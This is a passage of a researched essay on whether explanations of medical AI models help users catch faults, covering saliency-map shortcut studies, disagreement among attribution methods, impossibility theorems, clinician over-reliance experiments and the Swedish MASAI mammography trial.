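The team simulated a user who doesn't know about the shortcut by comparing faulty and normal models on images without the tag. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both (a similarity score of 0.75), so its maps would not have raised suspicion. The other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the team's rule of thumb, so the fault did alter their maps. But a user normally has only one model and would not know how its maps should look. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts, but its evidence also comes from comparing faulty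 models with normal ones.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The median ratings were:

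| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt, since their users rated the faulty model 3, a point below the normal one, while people without explanations rated both models 4. A rating of 3 is still a poor safeguard in a hospital. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can test for a shortcut only if someone has thought to name it.

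These experiments covered only images and methods available by 2022. They still weaken the best argument for using explanations alongside testing, which is that explanations can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Once a user suspects the tag, she can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. The researchers used this test, which requires no explanation, to establish which models were faulty.

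### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features the methods ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. One recalled a refused loan where a past bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

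The team turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's salary first, debts second and age third, while another ranks debts first, salary second and savings third. Two of the three features match, so the feature agreement is 2/3. No feature holds the same position in both lists, so the rank agreement is 0. The other four measures either include signs in these comparisons or compare the order of features that the user selects.

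Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

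The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, though usually no more than they did about neural networks. Anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression, so this disagreement can't be due to difficulty seeing inside the model. Some of it probably arises because the methods measure different things, as in the admission example. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that any particular method is wrong, but the user still has to choose between them.

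In a further study, the team showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An explanation chosen this way does little to justify trust, because another method might have given the opposite reason.

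### What attributions cannot guarantee

Better software would not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to all features add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, the value the method assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to prefer these methods.

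Completeness alone can prevent an attribution from showing how a prediction would respond to a small change in a feature. Suppose a model predicts risk from body temperature alone, giving 10 per cent at a baseline of 37°C and 30 per cent for a patient at 40°C. Any complete method must credit the patient's temperature with +20 percentage points. But the predicted risk might be rising at 40°C, or it might have peaked at 39°C and be falling. The attribution is +20 in both cases, so a doctor can't tell from it whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the prediction.

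The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet these conditions, whereas linear models do not. Under them, any rule for inferring the model's behaviour near the patient from the attribution satisfies

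specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well. However, this is a worst-case result, meaning that no rule works for every model of this type. Attributions may still be informative about the models people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. On simple tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image tests varied single pixels, which few users care about, so the results for tables are more relevant to a doctor.

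*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for strongly correlated features. Suppose one pneumonia model relies mainly on asthma and an equally accurate one relies mainly on wheezing. A ranking that must put one of these features first will either change from model to model or misdescribe one of the models. The proof assumes only a large set of good models, which Rudin called the Rashomon set. A hospital that retrains its model every year could therefore see the stated reasons change while the accuracy stays the same, even if each year's reasons are correct.

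### Explanations from someone with an interest in the answer

The person who provides an explanation may not want it to be informative. In a 2023 talk that Jessica Hullman described on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg contrasted cooperative settings, where provider and user both want the best explanation, with adversarial ones. A lender that has refused a loan, for example, has little reason to reveal what would have changed the decision, since applicants might change just enough to qualify. Different methods give different explanations of the same output, and small changes to a model can also alter them, so the lender can choose an explanation that is technically defensible but hides what matters.

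A provider could go further and design the model so that its explanations mislead. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP can make a biased model look harmless. Both methods rely on the model's responses to artificial cases, which may differ from its responses to real people.

The argument depends on the provider controlling both the choice of method and access to the model. An auditor who can run the model on cases she chooses, including real ones, is much harder to mislead, but she is then relying on tests.

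Von Luxburg also sees limits in the cooperative setting. We can write the earlier admission model as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 for an abnormal result. The last term is the interaction between the two results, which the Shapley values of 0.5 don't show because they divide it equally between them. Extended Shapley values report interactions separately, and they recover the model exactly if they include interactions among as many features as the model combines. With 46 features, though, there are 15,180 possible triples, and a deep network may combine far more than three features at once, so an exact explanation would have too many terms for anyone to read.

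### Testing the explanation

One reply, recommended by Bilodeau and colleagues, is to state exactly what the user wants to know and then run the model on inputs altered to answer that question. The doctor worried about a mixed-up blood sample would enter a normal result and see whether the recommendation changed. This is more dependable than inferring the answer from an attribution, but she has to know which change to try.

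Schuster and Boge (2025) propose in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that explanations should instead be required to be robust. Each method must first give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Guided backpropagation failed the second part of this requirement when it produced the same map for a trained network and a random one. Methods that meet the requirement must then agree with one another if they serve the same explanatory goal. Without the shared-goal condition, the removal test and Shapley values would count against each other in the admission example, even though both are correct.

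Agreement between explanation methods is better evidence when the methods are unlikely to share a fault. Two methods that both trace the outline of a bird will agree about every network, and Schuster and Boge admit that methods can agree and be wrong. Their criteria can rule out an explanation but can't show that it is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is much weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

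Explanations can also be used more modestly, as a source of hypotheses. Schuster and Boge note that attributions can sometimes point to possible causes, which researchers then confirm by experiment. A false alarm does little harm because the experiment exposes it, but a fault that the attributions miss stays hidden. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the attributions has therefore learned much less than one who finds something and confirms it.

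Before a doctor relies on an explanation without such a follow-up, someone must have tested the method that produced it. Testing is difficult because researchers usually don't know what a model relies on, so they can't check whether the explanation is right. They can plant a shortcut for a model to learn, but they then have to assume that a method that works on their planted models will also work on the hospital's. This is like assuming that a sepsis model will perform as well at a new hospital as it did at the old one.

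*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) responds to this problem by requiring a new "licence" for each model. It sets nine checks for a tool that interprets a model's neurons. Two are pass-or-fail tests of whether the tool's readings differ from what its arithmetic or sampling alone would produce. The other seven measure how much the readings depend on factors such as the number and length of the prompts, and so indicate which uses are safe. Passing shows that a reading is more than an artefact, but does not establish that it is correct.

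A hospital could test whether the chest-pain model's explanations support the way doctors use them. If the screen lists the blood test as the main reason for a score, staff could change that result in several hundred old records and check whether the score moves more than when they change a feature ranked low on the screen. They would need to repeat this check whenever the supplier updated the model.

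## An experiment with clinicians shown faulty AI advice

An accurate explanation of a model protects people only if those who read it reject the model's bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised experiment to test whether clinicians do this. They published the results in *JAMA* in December 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. American regulators had recommended that developers make a model's logic visible so that clinicians could catch its mistakes, but there was little evidence that this would work.

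In an online survey, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, so each case produced three answers that could be right or wrong.

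According to The Hospitalist, clinicians judged nine cases, the first two without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One randomly chosen group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw a saliency heat map laid over the X-ray.

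The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. Each clinician saw one of them. The first gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over, and the second gave a high likelihood of heart failure to everyone with a body-mass index of 30 or more. The third predicted COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. For the other two diagnoses, clinicians saw the accurate model's predictions.

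The results cover the 457 randomised clinicians who completed at least one case. Of these, 231 saw predictions alone and 226 also saw heat maps. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the number of participants as 572, which probably includes people who began the survey but never completed a case.

Without AI, 73.0 per cent of the clinicians' answers were correct (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points, with confidence intervals:

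| | Predictions alone | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have done slight harm or may have undone more than half of the damage from the biased model. Heat maps were not an adequate safeguard, since clinicians who had them still did clearly worse than they had with no AI, but the experiment doesn't show that the maps are useless.

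The averages understate the bias's effect on clinicians, because the models were biased on only one of the three diagnoses in each case. If accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, because clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. One would expect this if they followed models biased towards finding disease.

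### Why the heat maps did not help

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of the maps. The accurate model's map highlights part of a lung. The biased pneumonia model was actually a network trained to predict age, and its map highlights the bones, whose density indicates age. This map contained a clue to the fault, although saliency maps are often unfaithful to the model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the clue to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it.

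To benefit from the map, a clinician had to look at it as well as the prediction, and know that the colours mark what influenced the model, not where the disease is. She then had to recognise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia and suspect that the model had used them for something else. This is much easier for someone who knows that models can learn shortcuts, but AuntMinnie reports that 66.7 per cent of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Finally, she had to set the prediction aside and make the diagnosis herself. The map did not help her make the diagnosis, because an 85-year-old may well have pneumonia even if the model considered only the patient's age.

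In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care physicians prescribed treatment for simulated sepsis patients after receiving safe or unsafe AI recommendations. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but no longer at the accompanying explanations. The study was small, but it suggests that doctors who are suspicious of advice don't necessarily use the explanation to check it.

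Jabbour's results come from written cases in a web survey. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, though she may have less time. The participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34. The experiment tested only image-based explanations, and radiologists might have read the maps better. Clinicians had little training and only six AI-assisted cases to learn what the maps meant, so longer training might have produced a better result. But the biases were cruder than most real ones, and subtler faults would presumably be harder to spot.

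### A readable model can distract its users

Heat maps are hard to interpret, so a model that people can read might give better results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the prediction. The predictions were the same across conditions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

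People who saw how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model, whose workings were hidden. On ordinary apartments, users would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Anyone who could see that figure had a direct clue to the error. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second and fourth experiments gave the same result.

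Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who were warned, people who saw the model's workings did about as well as those who didn't. There was also no such difference in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

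The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so the result may not apply to doctors reading a familiar risk score. It also doesn't contradict the pneumonia case, where researchers studied the rules before anyone used them on patients. Although being able to read the model hindered participants making estimates, it helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the three-bathroom problem. They found it by looking at the model's coefficients, and say this would have been harder with a black box.

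### Over-reliance and why it is hard to measure

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) traces both to users' failure to match their trust to the system. An experimenter has to measure both to judge whether reliance is appropriate, because anything that makes people more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

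*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed how an overall accuracy figure can hide this. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy, the AI with 87 per cent, and the two together with 75 per cent. Explanations could have helped there just by persuading people to defer to the AI, in which case letting the AI decide alone would have helped more.

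Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 recruits judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, with or without an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw words highlighted as an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert had written them.

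For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 42 of 50 reviews. Without explanations, a participant accepts 40 of the 42 correct answers and 4 of the 8 wrong ones, so she gets 44 reviews right. With explanations, she accepts 41 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. She still gets 44 right, but she catches only 3 of the AI's mistakes instead of 4, which would matter a good deal if the mistakes she misses are the dangerous ones.

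Agreement with wrong advice isn't always over-reliance, since the participant might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers can ask for her answer both before and after the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment and calculated the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a participant first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1.2 million and she settles on $1 million, the weight is 0.5. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the model's. Asking for a first estimate may also change how people work, by making them look at the apartment before they see the prediction. The researchers think this may be why the harm from seeing the model's workings disappeared in that experiment. If so, an experiment that measures reliance this way may underestimate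 over-reliance among people who normally see the advice first.

Someone can also rely on a model reasonably and still be wrong. Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients, a doctor alone would be right for 75, and she has no way to tell which ten predictions are wrong. Her best policy is to follow all 100. An experimenter who counts accepted errors would find that she accepted all ten, which looks like complete over-reliance. Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline criticised such experiments in 2025 because participants often lack information that even a perfectly rational person would need to find the right answer. A fairer measure compares the doctor with the best anyone could do given the same information, but researchers cannot calculate it without knowing how informative each part of the display is.

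These experiments focus less on under-reliance, although it can make a good model worthless. This may have happened with emergency dispatchers who received alerts without reasons.

### When explanations have helped

Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues found that explanations clearly improved people's decisions in two experiments on mushroom picking. In the first, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that identified mushrooms from pictures, and had to pick the edible ones and leave the poisonous ones. Some also saw which parts of the picture had influenced the app, along with example pictures. These people made better decisions than those who saw only the app's answer, and their trust in the app better matched its performance. The team repeated the experiment with 328 visitors to an Austrian arts festival, who walked through an artificial forest with a tablet. Explanations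 again improved decisions, but had no significant effect on trust this time.

The example pictures may account for the difference from Jabbour's result. A user can check the app's answer by comparing pictures of the species it named with the mushroom in front of her, but a heat map on an X-ray doesn't let a clinician check whether the patient has pneumonia. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had worked on the Bansal study, argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only so far as they help people verify the answer. That fits both results, although people in the mushroom experiments got both kinds of explanation together, so we can't tell which helped. In the first experiment, a lesson on how the AI worked made no difference, so a little training may not make heat maps more useful either.

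Across many experiments, the average benefit of explanations is small or absent. Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2022 and found that explained advice was better than no advice, but no better than the same kind of advice without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, judged only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) to have a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone and 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further increase was not significant.

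Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2024, covering 74 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations didn't account for the differences between studies. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and suggested that a lack of feedback may be one reason. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session without finding out how often she or the AI had been right.

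Berger and colleagues compared the performance of a person and AI working together with that of the better of the two alone. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it did better by 0.30, though the credible interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). People may need feedback to learn which explanations accompany good advice.

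That is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, told participants after each review whether they had been right, but also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which gave people and the AI more room to correct each other's mistakes. When Berger and colleagues checked other features of the studies one at a time, the direction of the result stayed the same, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

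### Measuring usefulness instead of trust

Many studies have judged explanations by asking users how much they trust the system. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) traces this habit to developers who wanted sceptical customers to accept their software. The paper proposes measuring whether an explanation helps people perform a task. One randomly chosen group does the task with the AI's output, another also gets the explanation, and the experimenter compares their performance. For context, the experimenter also measures how well people and the AI each do alone. If the AI does best alone, automating the task may be better than explaining the AI's output.

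Other studies support their doubts about trust. In one of the eight stronger studies in the imaging review, 118 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the model's output, scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these scores don't measure whether people make better decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat assistant that could answer questions about the model. People who used the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly over-relied on the system's advice. A version of the assistant built on a large language model increased over-reliance further.

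Jabbour's experiment is close to the design that Davis and colleagues recommend. They would consider the claim that an explanation is useful falsified if the groups didn't differ significantly. But Jabbour's heat maps made no significant difference with the biased model, and a benefit of seven points was still possible. Researchers would do better to decide in advance how large a benefit would be worth having, and recruit enough people to detect it.

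The result also depends on which mistakes the experimenter includes. If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only the accurate model, they would have found an improvement of 4.4 points with heat maps and 2.9 without, and readers might have concluded that the maps were mildly useful. Anything that makes people more likely to follow advice will look useful if the advice is nearly always right. An experiment meant to support a hospital's decision therefore needs to include roughly the mistakes that the hospital's own model makes, which the hospital can learn only by testing it.

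How useful an explanation is also depends on the task. Davis and colleagues suggest showing people a wrong prediction with its explanation and asking why the model failed. The heat maps that didn't help Jabbour's clinicians might help a developer with that task, if the developer is looking for shortcuts the model relies on.

### Telling users how well the model works

On the validation view, users should instead receive the results of tests. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, list what a clinician should know about a model, including the patients it is meant for, the source of its data, its measured accuracy, the conditions in which it does worse, and how it expresses uncertainty. The list also includes the main variables the model uses, so it isn't purely about validation. *From Algorithm to Bedside* offers seven questions for clinicians,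 among them whether the developers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong. These lists are sensible, but people won't necessarily use information about performance well, and the same is true of explanations.

The simplest information is a single accuracy figure. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's stated accuracy affected how far people trusted it, but that the accuracy people observed also mattered and could change the effect of the stated figure. An overall figure also doesn't help people decide which predictions to reject. The model's confidence in each prediction might help, if it is calibrated. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing confidence helped participants trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, whereas explaining individual predictions did not. But showing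 confidence didn't make the final decisions more accurate, perhaps because participants had little information that the model lacked.

Bansal's experiment can't show how much confidence scores help, since everyone who received the AI's advice also saw its confidence. Such scores would not have protected clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, because the biased model gave every patient over 80 a high likelihood of pneumonia, so the likelihood itself was misleading. Confidence scores are reliable only for the kinds of patients on whom someone has checked them.

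Information about where a model fails looks more promising. Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with 225 people on detecting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds, and told participants how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it was strong. The warning about odd apartments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's fourth experiment similarly drew attention to an unusual case when people had to judge it, and it helped whether or not they could see the model's workings.

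For Jabbour's clinicians, the equivalent would have been a note that the model reports pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, whether or not they have it. A clinician could act on that without interpreting a picture or knowing about shortcuts. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a note, so nobody knows how much of the 11-point loss it would have prevented. A hospital that knew of such a serious fault should withdraw the model or have it repaired anyway. Warnings make more sense for weaknesses that developers can't remove, such as poor performance in a rare disease. Nobody can warn clinicians about faults that haven't been found, and those are the faults that explanations were supposed to help them catch. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a model goes into use.

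Practice with feedback lets users discover a model's weaknesses. Daehwan Ahn and colleagues (2024) varied both feedback and interpretability in experiments with 1,511 people, which provided some of the direct evidence that the 74 earlier studies lacked. Feedback had a larger and more reliable effect on trust than interpretability did, but both had only modest effects on performance. Feedback is harder to arrange in medicine than in an online experiment, because clinicians may learn the correct diagnosis weeks later or never. A hospital could have staff practise on old cases whose outcomes it knows, including some that the model got wrong.

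There is less evidence for these alternatives than there is about explanations, and most of it comes from laypeople doing short tasks online. A direct test would repeat Jabbour's experiment with two more groups of clinicians, one given a statement of the model's known failures and the other given practice cases with feedback.

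## Randomised trials of unexplained systems in breast screening and emergency calls

London wanted trials that compare a system with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers in Denmark and Sweden ran randomised trials of two systems that did not explain their outputs to users. Swedish radiologists found more breast cancers with the help of one system. Danish emergency dispatchers did not clearly improve with the other, although it was better than they were at recognising a cardiac arrest.

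### How the Swedish trial worked

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Most mammograms are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could select which examinations need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023).

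From April 2021 to December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in south-west Sweden. After a radiographer took the images, the image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the woman's group. The radiologists knew, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The trial took anyone eligible for screening and only 172 women opted out, so the participants were very similar to the women the programme normally screens.

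The software, Transpara 1.7.0, is a deep-learning system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. Its developers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged the top 1 per cent of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were told to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

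Radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after examining the image without them. Each mark had its own score from 1 to 98. In one examination, the software circled a small mass and scored it 84, and the woman turned out to have an invasive cancer 5 mm across. The circle showed the radiologist where to look, but not what about the mass had led to the score.

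Lång and colleagues expected the scores to bias the radiologists and meant to use that bias. A radiologist who knows that an image is high-risk should be slower to dismiss a faint shadow, and one who knows that it is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms.

### What the successive reports found

The first report was a safety check on 80,033 women. The team could have stopped the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The detection rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 with double reading, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

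Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) covered all the participants in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The increase in detection was now 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51), perhaps because the radiologists had become used to the software. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, after screening has missed them. The results for the whole trial were:

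| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44 per cent. A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, if the extra ones would never have caused symptoms. This is why interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, matter. If earlier detection is useful, there should be fewer of them, because screening will have found some first.

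### Non-inferiority and its margin

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The margin was 20 per cent, so the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate with double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The procedure passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.2.

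With double reading, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers. The margin allowed up to 211 with AI. The trial's estimate was 155, with a confidence interval corresponding to about 114 to 208, so the result is compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, rightly calls the 12 per cent reduction non-significant. A smaller trial with the same ratio of 0.88 might have had an upper confidence limit of 1.25, and would then have failed to meet the margin.

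Lång and colleagues chose their margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. No statistical method can determine the right margin. A country with plenty of radiologists would have less reason to risk any increase in missed cancers.

The rates also imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI had found 76 more cancers, so even with 11 fewer interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group altogether. Randomisation should have made the groups similar, so unless this difference is chance, the other group probably has a similar number of cancers that nobody has yet found. Some will appear at later screenings, while others may never cause harm. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these two kinds, since finding either at screening raises it.

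Hernström and colleagues found some evidence that the extra cancers matter. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and the trial showed no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never progress. But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Researchers would have to follow both groups through further screening rounds to learn how many women benefited from earlier detection.

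### What the trial justifies

MASAI is good evidence about the screening procedure as a whole. In that Swedish population, with that version of the software, the procedure on average found more cancers with far fewer readings and without a large increase in interval cancers. The trial could establish this without anyone knowing how the software reached its scores.

The claim doesn't extend to the software by itself. Radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women it flagged as extra high risk. In the first report, they recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. If the software had recalled all 490, it would have recalled 301 more women, most of them probably healthy. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the scores and how much from the circles.

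A procedure that works well on average can work less well for some groups. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, were the only common type that radiologists found less often with AI (31 cases, against 40 without it). The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, so the difference may be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software gives lobular cancers low scores, but they cite a retrospective study that doesn't support this. Results were more encouraging for women with extremely dense breasts, for whom Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without.

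All the images came from one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists who read them worked at a single centre and were mostly experienced. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Lång and colleagues are storing the images so that they can run later versions of the software on them. Those runs would show how the scores had changed, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

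A woman whom the software has flagged may also want to know why she has to come back, and she can't learn that from the trial's success rate for 53,043 women. Her radiologist can still describe their own reading of the image, though, and a biopsy can establish whether the suspicious tissue is cancer without relying on the software. An unexplained flag is easier to accept when someone can check it this way before treatment begins.

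### Screening programmes elsewhere

Early in 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Evidence from other countries comes mainly from non-randomised studies, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports two of these. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. Both results agree with MASAI, but other differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the improvement.

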